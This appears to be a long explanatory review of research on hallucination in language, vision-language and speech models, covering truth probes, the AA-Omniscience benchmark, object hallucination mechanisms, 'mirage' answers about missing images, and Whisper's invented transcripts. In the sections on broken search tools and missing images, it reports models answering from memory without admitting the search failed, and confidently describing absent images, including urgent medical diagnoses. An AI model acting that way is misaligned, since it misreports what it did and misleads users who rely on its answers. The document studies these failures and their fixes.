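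Other researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input and estimates whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), trained probes on all but one of a set of topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the remaining topic. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. The statements all had a similar form, however, so the probes may transfer less well to statements in other forms. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), found that such probes could fail on the same statements with "not" added.

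Transfer between different kinds of question is even worse. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect a model's errors on one dataset, found that the probes generally did not work on others, and concluded that models have no universal signal for truth. A company could still train a probe for a narrow use, such as questions about its own products, but it would need labelled examples from that use and access to the model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

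### Obscure facts and invented ones

If models are more likely to guess when a name is half-familiar, they should guess more about obscure things that exist than about invented ones. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, in seven sets of 50. For art and for research papers, they wrote one set about invented items and one about real but obscure ones. The real items were works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The two sets in each subject used the same question templates, so they differed only in whether the items were real. The other three sets asked about extremely obscure or fabricated facts in geography, history and science.

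In both art and research, the models declined questions about invented items more often than questions about the obscure real ones, and they gave more false answers about the real ones. The subject area seemed to make little difference. Bang and colleagues had similarly found in HalluLens that models often recognised that an entity did not exist.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains some trace of an obscure painting but none of an invented one, and that this makes a model more likely to guess about the obscure painting, because the guess has some chance of being right. This explanation fits the findings about names well, but the experiment examined only the models' answers, not their internal activity. With 50 questions in a set, random variation alone can shift a rate by several percentage points, so only the large gaps are informative.

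A user who asks a chatbot about a made-up book and sees it decline to answer has tested the easier case. The chatbot is more likely to give a false answer about a real book that few people have written about.

### Knowledge and willingness to decline

AA-Omniscience measures how much a model knows and how often it guesses. Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis built the original version in 2025 from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. The model gets no documents or tools. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident and told that declining is better than a wrong answer, so the test measures how often models guess despite being warned not to.

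One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of answers in these four classes, the main score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

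Artificial Analysis now calls this the net score. It runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds. In 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, which would score zero, would have ranked fourth.

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 and says the new version has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because its questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

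At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 68% of answers correct and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its hallucination rate, again measured as wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, was 11%.

These figures are enough to work out how many of all the answers were wrong. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the percentage wrong is 11% of whatever it did not get right:

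$$c - i = 54, \qquad i = 0.11\,(100 - c)$$

The solution is about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table gives the same calculation for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku, both from the 2025 version. The last column excludes partial answers and declined questions.

| Model (version of the test) | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Right, of answers either right or wrong |
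|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |

How accurate a model is and how willing it is to decline a question are separate properties. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answered about 9 more correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more incorrectly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone brainstorming quiz questions might prefer Fable 5.1, but someone looking up a drug dose should not.

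A model can decline often without being good at picking which questions to decline. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined far more questions than GPT-5, and its hallucination rate was less than a third as high. But it also answered far fewer questions correctly, and the answers it did give were correct about as rarely as GPT-5's. Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were much more reliable, with more than nine in ten correct.

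Gemini 4 Argon, a different model from Carbon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three and therefore at most 46. Together, these figures mean that Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to half of the questions that it now declines or answers partially, its wrong answers would stay at 22% of the total, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%.

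Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking of models, and gives accuracy twice the weight. So at least one prominent leaderboard now penalises guessing, contrary to the general pattern Kalai and colleagues describe.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Some evidence suggests that this helps a model recognize when it has no basis for an answer, but other evidence suggests that it leads the model to justify an answer anyway.

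Kirichenko and colleagues found in *AbstentionBench* (2025) that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. In the short-question experiment by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more questions with its thinking mode on, especially about obscure real items, whereas DeepSeek's models tended to decline fewer.

The two studies tested somewhat different things. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after training for reasoning, and many of their questions had no answer because they rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Fan and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking modes, mostly on facts that exist but are hard to know. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but they can't explain why two companies' models moved in opposite directions on the same questions.

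Fan and colleagues propose that only "effective thinking" makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. This mostly restates the finding unless someone can measure effectiveness separately from the result. A simpler possibility is that the companies reward different things in training. A model that earns points only for correct final answers learns to use its reasoning to reach an answer, while one that loses points for errors can learn to use its reasoning to check whether it has an answer.

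Reasoning cannot supply a fact that is missing from the weights. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy on the revised AA-Omniscience was 67% at its second-highest effort setting and 68% at its highest. GPT-5's 81% hallucination rate in 2025 came from its high reasoning setting, so the extra reasoning did not stop it from guessing.

### When the search tool is broken

A model with a search engine can also fail by answering from memory when the search doesn't work, leaving the user to assume that it looked the answer up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this in which the model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge the problem.

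At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its direct successor, GPT-6 Sol. The Luna models improved less, with the older one failing nearly three times as often as the new one. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so the results measure the models' own tendencies and not what a ChatGPT user would see.

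This is easier than judging one's own memory, because the model's input shows that its tool call returned nothing. o3 failed in a similar way when it described charts that testers had removed. The large drop between generations suggests that developers can train away much of this behaviour. The drop is weaker evidence about obscure facts, where the model receives no error message and has only a vague internal signal.

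## Why do models describe things that are not in the image?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Object hallucination occurs when such a model names an object that is not in the image. Unlike a chatbot asked for a stranger's birthday, which may lack the fact, the model has the photograph it is asked about, so the error must arise as it processes the image or produces the answer. The main suspected sources are the part of the model that encodes the image, the weight that the rest of the model gives to the image, and internal components that push the answer towards whatever usually appears in similar scenes.

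### From pixels to words

Many of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Its image encoder, CLIP, learned from pictures paired with text, so its embedding of a picture lies close to its embedding of a fitting description. A small network, the projector, converts the image embeddings into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, or decoder, receives a single sequence containing its standing instructions, the converted image, the user's request and whatever it has written so far.

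An error can enter at each stage. The encoder may give a dark, blurry rectangle nearly the same embedding as a phone. The projector may lose a detail that the encoder captured. The decoder may write "microwave" because descriptions of kitchens often include one. Researchers use the term "language prior" for the decoder's tendency to produce words that usually go together, whatever the image shows.

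Two older tests supply most of the measurements. CHAIR, from 2018, has a model describe photographs from COCO, a large collection with labels for the objects in each picture, and compares the objects it names with the labels. It yields two rates:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

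A description that names ten objects, two of them absent, has a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ of 20%. The metric doesn't penalize leaving objects out, so a model can improve its score by writing less. POPE, from 2023, measures how often a model correctly answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is an elephant in the image. In its adversarial version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. A wrong answer isn't always a hallucination, because the model may also answer no when the object is there.

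### Does the encoder misread the image?

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested whether its encoder, CLIP, could answer them alone. They decided whether an object was present from the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the picture and its embedding of "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. The encoder got 83% of these questions right, and they concluded that object hallucinations come mainly from the language model.

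That conclusion does not follow for invented objects. The precision (84%) and recall (98%) that they report for the encoder imply roughly this breakdown of every 100 questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong:

| LLaVA-1.5's mistake | Questions | Encoder right |
|---|---|---|
| Said "no" to an object that was present | 82 | 80 |
| Said "yes" to an object that was absent | 18 | 3 |

LLaVA-1.5's encoder had almost always registered the objects that the model overlooked, so those errors arose later in the model. But when the model invented an object, the encoder usually made the same mistake. The encoder got 83 of the 100 questions right, and answering "yes" every time would have got 82. The encoder's mistakes may themselves come from associations. CLIP could place a picture of a kitchen close to the word "microwave" simply because the two often occur together in its training data.

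Ren and colleagues also compared the decoder's probabilities for the next token with and without the image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 1.20 where LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly and 0.46 where it answered wrongly, so the image had less influence on the wrong answers. In one example, a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 writes "seven" with or without a picture of Snow White and six dwarfs. The language prior explains that case well. The overall figures are harder to interpret, because in most of the wrong answers the model probably missed an object that was there, and because an unclear picture would also have little influence.

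Models often depend little on the image even when they are right. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, replaced 500 photographs with mostly noisy versions and measured how much the probability of each token in LLaVA-1.5's original descriptions changed. For most tokens that named objects, the probability changed little, whether the object was real or hallucinated. The earlier words of a description often make the next object predictable, and many tokens only complete a name that the model has already begun.

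### Does the model give the image too little weight?

In each layer of the decoder, attention weights determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. The weights for each token add up to 1, so researchers can measure the share that goes to the image. A common view is that this share is smaller when the model names a hallucinated object than when it names a real one, and many proposed fixes try to increase it.

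Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, showed that this comparison can mislead. They analysed LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 5,000 COCO images. Attention to the image fell as a description went on, and hallucinated objects tended to come late. On average, hallucinated objects therefore received less image attention than real ones. But at most positions in the text, they received as much or more. Made-up numbers show how both can be true:

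| | Early mentions | Late mentions | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real objects | 80, at 10% | 20, at 4% | 8.8% |
| 100 hallucinated objects | 20, at 11% | 80, at 5% | 6.2% |

Repetition also distorts the comparison between real and hallucinated objects. The first mention of an object draws more on the image than later mentions do, and models usually mention a hallucinated object only once. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared.

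The same problem may affect some of the evidence for the language prior. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that models attended more to the words they had already written when they named a hallucinated object. Across three older models, a detector using only this signal scored 85, where chance is 50. But a word late in a description has more earlier words to attend to, so the detector may partly be picking up how late the word appears.

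Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO photographs. When the model names an object, most of its attention to the image occurs in layers 20 to 27 of 32. They found no systematic difference in that attention between real and hallucinated objects. They then examined what the model extracted from the regions it attended to most, using the logit lens, which applies the decoder's final step to an intermediate layer to convert the numbers there into words. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the region yielded fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it wrote "cell phone" about a picture without one, the region was a blurry patch of ground and yielded nothing related.

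This mismatch can be used to detect hallucinated objects, though not precisely. About 79% of the objects the detector flagged were hallucinated, and it found about 80% of all hallucinated objects. For a detector based on the amount of attention, the figures were 65% and 72%.

Wang and colleagues next covered the image regions that had received the most attention and had the model describe the picture again. In about two-thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared from the description, which suggests that the model had mistaken something ambiguous for it, such as a round, ceramic-looking shape for a bowl. In the other third, the object remained and the attention moved to other regions, which suggests that the language prior was responsible.

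The 2:1 ratio is only a rough guide, since a model that describes an altered picture from scratch may leave out an object simply because the new description develops differently. The two causes can also combine. A model is more likely to describe a vague shape as a bowl if it is on a kitchen table than if it is on a road.

Another experiment suggests that the user's question, like the image, gets too little attention. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5's tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. On three of their six tests, it answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although only about half of the correct answers were "yes". Earlier research had found that the tokens before the image, which hold the standing instructions, often receive more than 70% of the decoder's attention. Chan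 and colleagues moved this share elsewhere in the model's last eight layers. Moving it to the user's question generally helped more than moving it to the image. They regard the "yes" bias as a distinct kind of hallucination, so the result may not carry over to free descriptions.

### Are there separate pathways for right and wrong answers?

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) searched five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for the components behind right and wrong answers. They ran each model normally on a POPE question, then again with enough noise in the image tokens to reduce its accuracy to chance. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one component's output from the normal run, and measured how far this moved the model towards the correct answer.

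After asking each model 1,000 questions, the researchers identified 26 to 48 components per model whose effect differed clearly between correct answers and hallucinations. They called the components with a larger effect during correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect during hallucinations the hallucination pathway.

To check these roles, they scaled down the outputs of the hallucination pathway, for example to a half or a quarter. On 400 other questions, this cut object hallucination by 40% to 76%, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen components did not help, and switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance. These results are good evidence that the components affect the answers, but some of the absolute changes are small. In LLaVA-1.6, for example,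 the 40% reduction was a drop from 5% to 3%, or at most eight answers.

The same change reduced errors about the relations between objects in three of the five models. It left errors about attributes mostly unchanged, so a wrong colour may have a different cause from an invented object.

When a model hallucinated, restoring a grounding component usually pushed it towards the wrong answer. This follows partly from the method, because the normal run gave the wrong answer on these questions. But the noisy run differed from the normal one only in the image, so information from the image seems to have contributed to the error. This fits better with the ambiguous regions that Wang and colleagues found, and with the encoder's mistakes in the NoLan experiment, than with the model simply ignoring the image.

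### Contrastive decoding and the cost of fixes

If the language prior causes an error, one remedy is to measure the prior and subtract it. Contrastive decoding does this by running the model twice for each token, once with the image and once without. With $l_m$ for a token's score with the image and $l_u$ for its score from the text alone, the version that Ren and colleagues use computes

$$l = l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u)$$

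and turns the new scores into probabilities as usual. The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction, and at zero the model works normally. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows a toaster but no microwave, and only these two words are possible:

| | "microwave" | "toaster" |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the image | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Score without it | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| New score, with $\alpha = 1$ | 3.0 | 4.6 |
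| Probability before | 55% | 45% |
| Probability after | 17% | 83% |

The image did not affect the score for "microwave", so that score stays the same, while the score for "toaster" rises because the image supported it. A stronger version sets $\alpha$ separately for each token, between 0.8 and 1.6, and corrects most where the image has made the least difference.

The method can make hallucinations worse when the picture itself is misleading. If a blurry patch raises the score of "phone" from 1.0 to 3.0, the correction raises it further, to 5.0. This is a serious weakness because Wang and colleagues estimate that ambiguous regions cause about two-thirds of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated objects.

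The results are mixed. On POPE, Ren and colleagues' method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by up to 6.45 points. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version, VCD, on free descriptions. VCD contrasts the picture with a distorted copy instead of removing the picture. With random sampling, it lowered the share of hallucinated objects from 25.0% to 22.9%, but always choosing the most probable token, with no correction, gave an even lower share of 20.4%.

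Other fixes alter the training. Shen and colleagues compared several on LLaVA-1.5, using the same training data:

| Method | Hallucinated, of objects mentioned | Labelled objects found | Length of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 16.9% | 78.7% | 100% |
| Standard training plus VCD | 16.9% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Training to stop earlier (EOS) | 9.1% | 66.9% | 54% |
| Less weight on tokens that depend on the image | 13.7% | 77.6% | 95% |

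EOS looks best on CHAIR, but much of its gain probably comes from describing less. Shen and colleagues' own method, in the last row, gives a smaller improvement with little downside. Surprisingly, it gives more weight in training to tokens that become less likely when the model has the image. Shen and colleagues had expected the opposite weighting to make the model rely on the picture. In most of their comparisons, that weighting did help the model find more real objects, but its effect on hallucination varied.

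Wang and colleagues choose the remedy according to the apparent cause. They cover ambiguous regions of the image, and where the language prior seems responsible, they add the evidence from the image back into the word scores. This cut LLaVA-1.5's share of hallucinated objects from 20.4% to 10.0%, and on a second test the model still mentioned about as many real objects as before. The method takes more computation because the model has to write its description again. Zohrabi and colleagues found that methods that change a model's internal activity often make the text less fluent and more repetitive. Liu and colleagues do not present their suppression of components as a fix that is ready for use.

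Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, and the most used of them is three years old. Newer models do not always hallucinate less. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates of 21.5% to 23% for LLaVA-1.6 models, 9.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 14% for its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions about whether an object exists. GPT-5.2 also hallucinated more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in their tests. Zhou, Song and colleagues suggest that a focus on reasoning can make a model's answers less faithful to the image, but released models differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish the cause.

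### Describing a missing image

Outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of commercial models, but they can change the input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without providing the images. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without any sign of doubt.

The main test has 200 questions in 20 categories, including medical scans, handwriting, birds, circuits and paintings. One is about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

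The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro described a Texas licence plate numbered BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 scored the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A vague reply that described nothing would therefore have counted too, although the published examples are specific.

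In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The model reported diseases much more often than normal findings, and some of them, such as heart attacks and melanoma, would need urgent attention. A failed upload in a medical app could produce the same situation. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat products than through the programming interface, but the difference disappeared when the prompt included a claim that an image was attached.

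### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. On individual benchmarks, the figure ranged from 60% to 99%.

This ratio makes no allowance for luck. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would keep 71% of a score of 70%. The published counts for GPT-5.1 allow a rough correction, which subtracts the score expected from random guessing (20% with five options, 25% with four) from both accuracies:

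| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |

Models keep about half of their above-chance performance without the images. Some questions can be answered from their text alone, and some wrong options are easy to eliminate. The models may also have learned the benchmarks' patterns from the web. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark.

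Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark on chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its training questions came from the same source as the test questions, so it could learn which answers usually went with which wording. This shows that ReXVQA is a badly flawed test of vision.

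To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks under this instruction than when it received the same questions with no mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in 5 and equal in 2. Checks that ask for a guess will therefore miss some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

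Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works in a different mode when it behaves as if it had an image, and draws on patterns it does not use when guessing. They acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism. The added instruction may also have changed the task in other ways, since it asked the model to write down the reason for its choice.

### What this says about perception

The missing-image questions do not measure how well a model sees, because a model with excellent vision could still invent a description when it receives no picture. In the benchmark runs, the instructions also gave models little opportunity to point out that the image was missing. Those for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM required the model to select exactly one answer.

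Strict formatting instructions can lead a model to answer questions about an image that is missing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more likely than earlier models to do this, partly because some prompts set strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed the format instead of saying that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues' main test had no such instructions, so formatting can't explain its high rates.

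A procedure called B-Clean gives better evidence about perception. It removed from three benchmarks every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. With the images restored, the three models got 67% to 73% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right, far above chance, so they were clearly using the pictures. On MedXpertQA-MM they got 39% to 52%.

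The models scored only 15% to 23% on MicroVQA, about what random guessing would give. This suggests that the microscope images helped very little, but B-Clean makes the question set unusually hard. It removes questions that were answered correctly by luck along with those that really leak the answer, and it keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

Some public reactions went further than the evidence. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited the top score on chest X-rays as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". The benchmark is flawed, but that score came from the small text-only model, which had no vision to test. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

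It is harder to tell whether a model used an image that it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone cannot show this, so it compares the answers with and without the image. This comparison is only a proxy, because a model that used the image may still give the same answer both times if the image confirms what the text already suggested.

### Training models to decline

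The newest models Asadi and colleagues tested date from late 2025, so the rates they report may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. In 2026, OpenAI tested whether its models admit that a search tool is broken, and the newer generation failed far less often than the previous one. A missing image should be as easy for a model to notice as a broken search tool.

Later work suggests that the problem remains common but treatable. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models, using 19,004 samples that included blank and unrelated images. They then added a CLIP-based filter that checks whether the picture matches the question before the system releases an answer. This lowered the rate to 7.5%, but the filter correctly sorted only 83.5% of the pictures into related, unrelated, and blank or noisy.

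*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) changes the models instead of filtering their answers. Its training first contrasts the correct image for a question with incorrect ones. Across ten base models, the share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer invented descriptions of blank images. The remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made the models decline some questions about valid images.

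## Why do speech and audio models report words and sounds that were never there?

Given a recording of an empty room, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper often returns a sentence instead of an empty transcript, much as vision-language models describe images that are missing. Whisper dates from 2022 but is still very widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) puts downloads of Whisper large-v3 at 4.6 million a month, about eight times those of its nearest open rival.

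### A decoder that has to choose silence

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter clips to that length. Its decoder predicts each word of the transcript from the encoded sound and the words it has already written. No ordinary token stands for silence, so the decoder can leave a recording blank only by starting with the token that ends the transcript. When the sound provides little evidence, the decoder's language prior favours writing words over ending the transcript. The same tendency leads image models to report microwaves in kitchens that don't have them.

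Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, compared the end token's score with that of the best-scoring word. On non-speech clips for which large-v3 had invented text, the end token started 4.9 points behind. At temperature 1, that gap makes the word about 134 times ($e^{4.9}$) as probable as the end token.

The end token's score tends to be higher when a clip contains no speech. In large-v3, it was higher for a random non-speech clip than for a random speech clip 99.9% of the time, compared with only 73% in the medium-sized version. But the increase is usually too small to raise the end token's score above those of the word tokens.

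### Subtitles and loops

The invented text often comes from online video. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of silence, noise and everyday sounds, and it produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth. A rarer output was "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a subtitling site. The model probably produces such lines because its training data include subtitles that show them over music or a silent closing screen. Subtitles also don't always record speech word for word. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) notes that professional subtitlers condense phrases and change tenses.

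A second kind of error is the loop, in which a model keeps repeating a word or phrase. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), on recognisers for older Dutch speakers, gives the example "Welcome to Amsterdam to Amsterdam to Amsterdam". The decoder continues from the text it has already written, so each repetition probably makes another more likely. Zolkepli tested recordings that repeat a word or phrase a known number of times. One model tested was turbo, a faster version of large-v3 with 4 decoder layers instead of 32. In the worst 5% of clips, it wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the recording contained.

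### Recognisers that align text with sound

An older design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), ties each piece of text to a moment in the recording. For every short slice of sound, the model outputs a letter, a word piece or a blank. Software then merges repeats and removes the blanks, so "c, c, blank, a, t, blank" becomes "cat". For silence, the model outputs a run of blanks, which it also produces throughout normal speech. Transducers (RNN-T) use blanks too, but their output also depends on the text so far.

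Borodin and colleagues ran both kinds of recogniser on 630 clips without speech. The table also gives the recognisers' word error rates on clear speech. Word error rate is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Recogniser | Design | Word errors, clear speech | Silent clips with text | All non-speech clips with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | Free-running decoder | 3.4% | 100% | 96.2% |
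| Whisper large-v3 | Free-running decoder | 2.0% | 25% | 77.0% |
| Canary-1B | Free-running decoder | 1.4% | 100% | 77.5% |
| HuBERT-large | CTC | 2.0% | 0% | 61.4% |
| wav2vec2-large | CTC | 1.7% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Conformer-RNN-T | Transducer | 1.7% | 0% | 1.9% |

The aligned models were about as accurate on clear speech, and none produced text for silence. They sometimes hallucinated text for other sounds, and HuBERT-large did so for every music clip, but this text is usually short fragments rather than fluent sentences.

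Rates for the same model vary widely. Large-v3's rate was 40.3% with Barański and colleagues and 77.0% here. On Zolkepli's non-speech sounds, its rate was 89.9% when only words counted and 100% when a lone full stop also counted. The surrounding software probably matters too. OpenAI's program includes safeguards, such as a separate no-speech score, that are missing from vLLM, a popular system for running models.

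### "Careless Whisper"

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined how these errors affect real speakers. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 segments, averaging 10 seconds each, through Whisper twice. They then looked for extra text that differed between the runs and checked it by hand.

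"Careless Whisper: Speech-to-Text Hallucination Harms" reports confirmed invented phrases or sentences in 187 audio segments, or 1.4% of those tested. This is probably an undercount, because the study found inventions by comparing two Whisper transcriptions of each segment and so missed any that were identical in both. In one case a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."

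Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Some contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, and others made up names, relationships or illnesses. A third category, false authority, includes invented web links but also less serious errors such as "Thank you for watching!"

The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses may explain the difference, since the aphasia recordings had no voice for 41% of their duration, compared with 15% for the control recordings. Barański and colleagues found support for this explanation by adding non-speech sound before or after the speech in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the resulting files when the added sound lasted one second, and in 44.5% when it lasted 30 seconds.

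OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. In the spring, before the update, 312 of 374 transcripts made from 187 audio segments had contained invented text. In December, only 12 of 187 did. A fine-tuned version, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), produced no harmful invented text on the same recordings, but it repeated text in a loop on ten of them.

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable errors in five rival companies' services and called the problem specific to OpenAI. Their comparison favoured the rivals because it used segments on which Whisper had already failed. A later audit by largely the same team, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoided this bias. It tested six services using transcripts from October 2023 and confirmed 56 cases of invented text, all from Whisper and 53 of them in transcripts of speech by people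 with aphasia.

### Calming the decoder

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Whisper large-v3 that make it produce text when there is no speech. The model's decoder has 20 attention heads in each layer. They switched off heads with the same number in every layer and measured how often the model still produced text from 8,732 clips of city sounds. Heads 1, 6 and 11 contributed most to the false text, so they fine-tuned only those heads, using 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts.

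| Version of large-v3 | Non-speech clips with any output | Word errors, clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Three heads fine-tuned | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder fine-tuned | 0.01% | 100% |

The last version had apparently learned to write nothing. Fine-tuning three heads worked far better, but this does not prove that those heads cause the problem, because Borodin and colleagues got similar suppression by training randomly chosen parameters. In Canary, switching off the eight heads most associated with the problem lowered the rate only from 77.5% to 72.9%.

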